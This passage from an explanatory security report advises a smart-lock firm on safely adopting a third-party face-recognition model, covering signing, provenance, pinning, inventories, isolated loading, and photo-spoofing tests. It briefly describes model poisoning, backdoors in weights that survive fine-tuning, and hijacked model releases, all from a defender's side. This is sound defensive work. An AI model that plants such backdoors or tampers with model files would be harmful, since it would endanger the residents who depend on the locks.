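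4. The program signs the manifest with the key, which the publisher never needs again.
5. The program records the signature and certificate in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete old ones.
6. The publisher uploads the signature next to the model.
7. Before loading the model, the adopter's program checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If anything differs, it should refuse to load the model.

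The key is so short-lived that stealing it is of little use. A thief who takes over the publisher's login can still sign a bad model, but the log will then contain an entry that the publisher didn't make, which the publisher will notice only if they are watching the log.

At step 7, the adopter has to specify whose signature to expect. Open-OSS, the account that uploaded the counterfeit Privacy Filter, could have signed it with its own valid signature. Only an adopter who required OpenAI's signature would have caught the fake.

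The manifest also needs to cover every file in the release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes templates and other small files, which publishers often leave unsigned when they sign the weights. Signing every file and checking the signatures when the model runs would prevent this attack, but this is rare on open hubs. The adopter's program should reject files that aren't in the manifest. Otherwise, an attacker could add a Python script to a correctly signed model.

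Signing takes little time for most models. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed a 14-gigabyte language model in 1.4 seconds. Llama 3.1 405B, at nearly 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes. Verification requires the same hashing, plus about 6 milliseconds. Kliukovkin (2026) found in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that hashing a model during the download adds less than 0.1% to delivery time, while hashing it afterwards in a separate pass adds up to 53%. Neither delay matters much for a face model of a few hundred megabytes.

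A valid signature shows who released a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is harmless. A publisher can deliberately sign malware or unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned photos. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, also warns that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

### Which hubs check signatures

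NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. The catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge, and users can download the signature and verify it themselves. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more automatic prototype at Google's Kaggle, in which the hub signs each upload with the uploader's identity, verifies the signature and displays the result.

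Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes with their own keys, but fewer than 2% of its models used this option, according to earlier studies that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. IBM signs its Granite models and explains how to verify them, but warns that the feature is experimental and may change in ways that break existing setups. None of these hubs appears to refuse unsigned models. In July 2026, Kliukovkin wrote that adopters still had to set up verification by hand on the servers that run models.

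IBM's warning gives some support to the objection that signing tools are still too unstable to adopt. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest starting with the hubs, which could sign uploads automatically without changing the frameworks. That seems sensible, since publishers have mostly ignored a method that required them to manage keys.

The lock firm's face model is therefore probably unsigned. The firm can still sign the copy it has tested and have each lock check that signature before installing the model. The firm's own signature may be the more useful one, because the firm controls both the signing and the checking.

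### Build records and publishing accounts

Build provenance is a signed record of how a release was built. SLSA, a widely used framework for such records, covers the source repository, the exact version of the code and the build process. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists further details, including the build's settings and the hashes of its dependencies. An adopter can use the record to spot a package built outside the project's usual process.

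*Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO object detectors. The first malicious releases came out of the project's own build process with valid attestation records. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those releases had no records, so investigators could tell the two batches apart. An adopter who required a valid record would have rejected the second batch but installed the first.

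For models, the equivalent would be a record of the training process and data. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that trainers publish a cryptographic commitment to their training data. A trainer could later prove whether a picture was in the committed set without revealing the rest, which could help a person who wants to know whether a face model used her photo. The proof wouldn't show whether a picture in the set was poisoned. Proving that a large model was trained on the committed data is still impractical, so outsiders would have to trust the trainer about that.

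Publishing accounts need protection because an attacker who steals one can publish as its owner without forging anything. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, and note that some maintainers can change hundreds of models. One remedy is trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in April 2023. The project's build service receives a credential that expires soon after the upload, so there is no long-lived token to leak.

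Trusted publishing moves the risk to the build service. Nesbitt notes that anyone who compromises the build process can use it to publish a malicious release, as happened to LiteLLM in October. Such an attack would be harder if a maintainer had to approve each release by touching a physical security key, which a thief can't copy from a server log. That judgement is based on how such attacks work, and no trial has tested it on model publishers.

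### A private channel for reporting flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw and has no private way to report it must either keep quiet or tell everyone, including attackers, before a fix exists. A maintainer can avoid this with a short security policy. It should give a private address for reports, the expected reply time, and the kinds of problems the maintainer treats as vulnerabilities. For example, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives an email address for security concerns.

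An address for reporting security flaws is useful only if somebody reads the reports and tells users when to update. Because the Diffusers flaws were reported privately, adopters had almost three months to update before the details became public. Keras's developers, however, took almost a year to fix a reported flaw and then published no advisory.

The lock firm also needs such an address. British law already requires one, and customers or researchers may find problems in the lock that no upstream maintainer would recognise as theirs.

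### A model card that names missing defences

For a face model, the most useful safety notice might be two sentences long: "This model does not detect photos, screens or masks. Do not use it to control access without a separate check." The publisher could write it in a few minutes. A better model card would also distinguish defences the publisher knows are missing from attacks nobody has tested. If the publisher has measured how often the model accepts masks as a match, the card should give the rate and describe the masks.

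Few model cards seem to contain this kind of information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* generated inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every inventory had the basic required fields, but many had little or no information on limitations, safety risks and responsible use.

In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 developers who use them. Time pressure and technical complexity contributed to incomplete documentation, and the two groups disagreed about where to put important information. Only about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited developers responded, so the results may not represent those who didn't respond. Still, the findings suggest putting the notice both on the model card and in the documentation of the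 library that loads the model.

Nobody seems to have measured whether such notices lead to safer products. A developer may never open the model card, and someone who republishes the model may delete the notice. The main reason to write one is that it takes so little effort.

### Pinning an exact revision

A developer pins a model by requesting one exact revision of its repository instead of the newest one. On Hugging Face, each revision has a long identifier, which the developer can add to the loading call with one line of code. If the publisher later changes the repository, the developer's code still loads the pinned revision.

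Pinning kept the March malware out of the official LiteLLM image, and it would have protected Diffusers users from the flaw that depended on swapping files between two requests.

Pinning doesn't show that the files were good to begin with. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that a stored hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the developer recorded the hash. If she pinned the counterfeit Privacy Filter, she would get the same counterfeit every time. A publisher's signature helps with this, provided she knows which identity should have signed the file.

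The pin also has to cover any code that comes with the model, but in Transformers it doesn't always do so. The lock firm can avoid the problem by choosing a model that needs no such code.

The firm should also keep its own copy, because a publisher can delete a repository. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig advises teams to back up model weights as rigorously as databases.

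### An inventory of models and packages

When somebody announces a flaw, an inventory lets the firm quickly check whether any of its locks contain the flawed package or model. For each package, the inventory needs the name, version and hash. For each model, it needs the repository, revision, hash, file format, any parent model and the firm's changes. It should also record which version of the lock's software contains each item. A spreadsheet is enough for a single product, though a tool can generate the package part.

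Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that companies rarely keep track of how they alter models after downloading them. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of developers traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. A model's grandparent can matter because a backdoor may survive two rounds of fine-tuning.

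Cisco's tool is meant to trace a model's ancestry when that information is missing. It first compares the designs of two models and, if that is inconclusive, looks for similarities in their weights that tend to survive fine-tuning. The tool works on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Many face models have a different design, so the lock firm may have to rely on what the publisher discloses.

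Government guidance adds little practical detail here. According to Help Net Security, the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, identifies third-party AI components as an area to govern. The Cyber Resilience Act is more specific and will require the lock firm, from December 2027, to keep a machine-readable list of software components that covers at least its direct dependencies. The firm would be wise to include the face model in that list.

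### Loading models in isolation

Isolation limits what hostile code can reach. The firm downloads the model in a process with network access and checks its hash. It then starts a separate container that has no network connection, passwords or access keys and can reach only the model's folder and an empty output folder. The firm loads the model inside this container, converts it to safetensors if necessary, and runs its first tests. Only the converted weights leave the container.

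The July breach at Hugging Face spread because a machine that opened untrusted files also held credentials. Hugging Face later advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Isolation helps because malicious code can't send out passwords it can't access, though one incident isn't enough to tell how many attacks it would stop. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, also recommend testing models in isolated environments and turning on safe loading, but they give no figures for how much either step helps.

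Containers share the host machine's operating system kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let code escape. Running the conversion in a container also doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights, which remains in the converted file and is included in the lock with everything else.

Isolation inside the lock has a similar limit. The firm can run face recognition in a process that can't read the Wi-Fi password or change the lock's software. But an attacker who controls that process can still make it report that a resident is at the door, and the lock will open.

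### What each measure can and cannot fix

The table sets these measures, along with planned updates and tests of the finished product, against the four kinds of weakness. The entries are judgements based on how each measure works.

| Measure | Accidental code flaws | Malicious artefacts | Learned weaknesses | Missing defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | No | Exposes altered or substituted files | No | No |
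| Build provenance | No | Exposes releases from outside the usual build | No | No |
| Protected accounts | No | Blocks uploads with stolen tokens | No | No |
| Private reporting | Gets them fixed sooner | Gets them removed sooner | Only if maintainers accept such reports | Only if maintainers accept such reports |
| Model card | No | No | Warns adopters of known ones | Warns adopters |
| Pinning | No, and it delays fixes | Blocks later substitutions | No | No |
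| Inventory | Shows which products have them | Shows which products have them | Shows which products share a weak model | No |
| Isolation | Limits the damage | Limits hostile code, not backdoors | No | No |
| Planned updates | Install the fixes | Replace known bad files | Only with a better model | Only if the firm adds the defence |
| Tests of the product | Find some | Find a few backdoors | Measure them | Find them |

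Most of the measures concern files and who changed them. An adopter who signs, pins and records everything can still sell a face-recognition lock that opens when shown a photo. Only the measure in the last row is likely to reveal this flaw before someone exploits it.

### The lock firm's first week

Suppose the firm has two developers with 80 hours between them in a week. The hours below are rough estimates for one lock with a simple enrolment app. Quick tasks and those that address likely attacks come first, except where one task depends on another.

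| Task | Hours | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model, pin it and record its hashes | 6 | Everything else depends on the choice |
| Set up isolated loading | 8 | The firm should do this before it opens the file |
| Turn on presentation attack detection (PAD) and test with photos and screens | 16 | This attack takes the least skill |
| Fix the versions and hashes of all packages | 4 | Cheap, and blocks many hijacked releases |
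| Protect accounts and delete old tokens | 4 | Cheap, and a stolen account could affect every lock |
| Write the inventory | 6 | The details are still fresh |
| Publish a reporting address and the lock's known limits | 4 | Customers need both before they buy |
| Rehearse an update | 14 | Later fixes depend on it |
| Test the enrolment app, glasses and hats | 12 | Less likely attacks, or less certain results |

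The total is 74 hours, which leaves six for surprises.

Adopters should prefer safetensors weights from a publisher with a long record and a network definition from an established library. Accuracy matters too, but a small gain on a public test is a poor reason to accept a model that requires running code shipped with it.

For the photo test, the developers could enrol 20 volunteers and show the lock four fakes of each: a matte print, a glossy print, a phone screen and a tablet. If all n attempts fail, the highest success rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

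1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 attempts this is about 14%, and with 80 it is 3.7%. The formula assumes independent attempts, but four fakes of the same person under the same lamp aren't quite independent, so the true limit is somewhat higher. The volunteers should also try to get in with their real faces, by day and by night, because a detector that rejects every photo may also be rejecting residents.

If 30 of the 80 fakes open the lock, the firm can't finish in a week. It could try another detector or add an infrared camera, which would take longer and raise the price. Requiring a PIN as well as a face would be quicker. An intruder with a perfect photo and three guesses at a random four-digit PIN would get in about once in 3,300 tries. The lock would be less convenient for residents, and the firm might have to stop advertising it as hands-free.

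The update rehearsal works only if the lock can already install signed updates over the internet. If it can't, the firm should build or buy that ability before it sells any locks, which will take more than a week. The rehearsal should include an update that fails halfway, since a lock that won't restart may leave a family outside.

It should also include a change of face model. Two models generally produce different embeddings for the same face, so embeddings from the old model can't be matched against those from the new one. Unless the firm has kept everyone's enrolment photos, which creates a privacy risk, every resident has to enrol again. The firm can prepare by adding a "please enrol again" message to the app and providing another way to open the door in the meantime.

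In the last 12 hours, the developers can upload broken and oversized pictures to the enrolment app, preferably with a tool that generates thousands of them. They can also run the test with different glasses and hats, which may reveal a backdoor but can't rule one out.

### The first year of operation

After the first week, the firm might need about a day a month. An automatic tool can check the packages against lists of known flaws every night. Once a month, the developers can install the available updates on a test lock, except those released in the past few days that don't fix a security flaw. If that goes well, they can update a small group of customers first and everyone else a few days later. The monthly schedule is a judgement that balances time for testing against how long known flaws stay in place.

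The firm needs to repeat the photo test whenever it changes the camera, the face model, the detector or a threshold. This includes changes that look minor, such as a new supplier for the same type of camera, because detectors can fail badly on unfamiliar cameras.

Suppose a maintainer announces a flaw in an image decoder in month four. The inventory shows that both the enrolment server and the locks contain the decoder. The server opens pictures from strangers, so the firm updates it the same day. The locks decode only pictures from their own cameras, so their fix can wait for the monthly update. Without the inventory, the firm might spend that day looking for the decoder.

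In month seven, somebody steals the model publisher's account and uploads a new version containing malware. The locks don't change, because the firm pinned the old revision and keeps its own copy. The developers compare the hash of that copy with their records and then ask when the theft happened. If the account was stolen before they downloaded the model, they have to treat their copy as suspect too.

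A harder case arises in month ten, when a researcher writes to the reporting address to say that a certain pair of glasses opens the lock. The signature is valid and the hashes match, so those checks don't reveal the problem. The firm first has to reproduce the result. If the glasses work, it can immediately require a PIN through a settings update, then find another model and ask every resident to enrol again. It should also tell the publisher, since other products may use the same weights. If burglars are already using the trick, the firm has 24 hours to warn the authorities, so the developers should decide in the first week who would send the warning.
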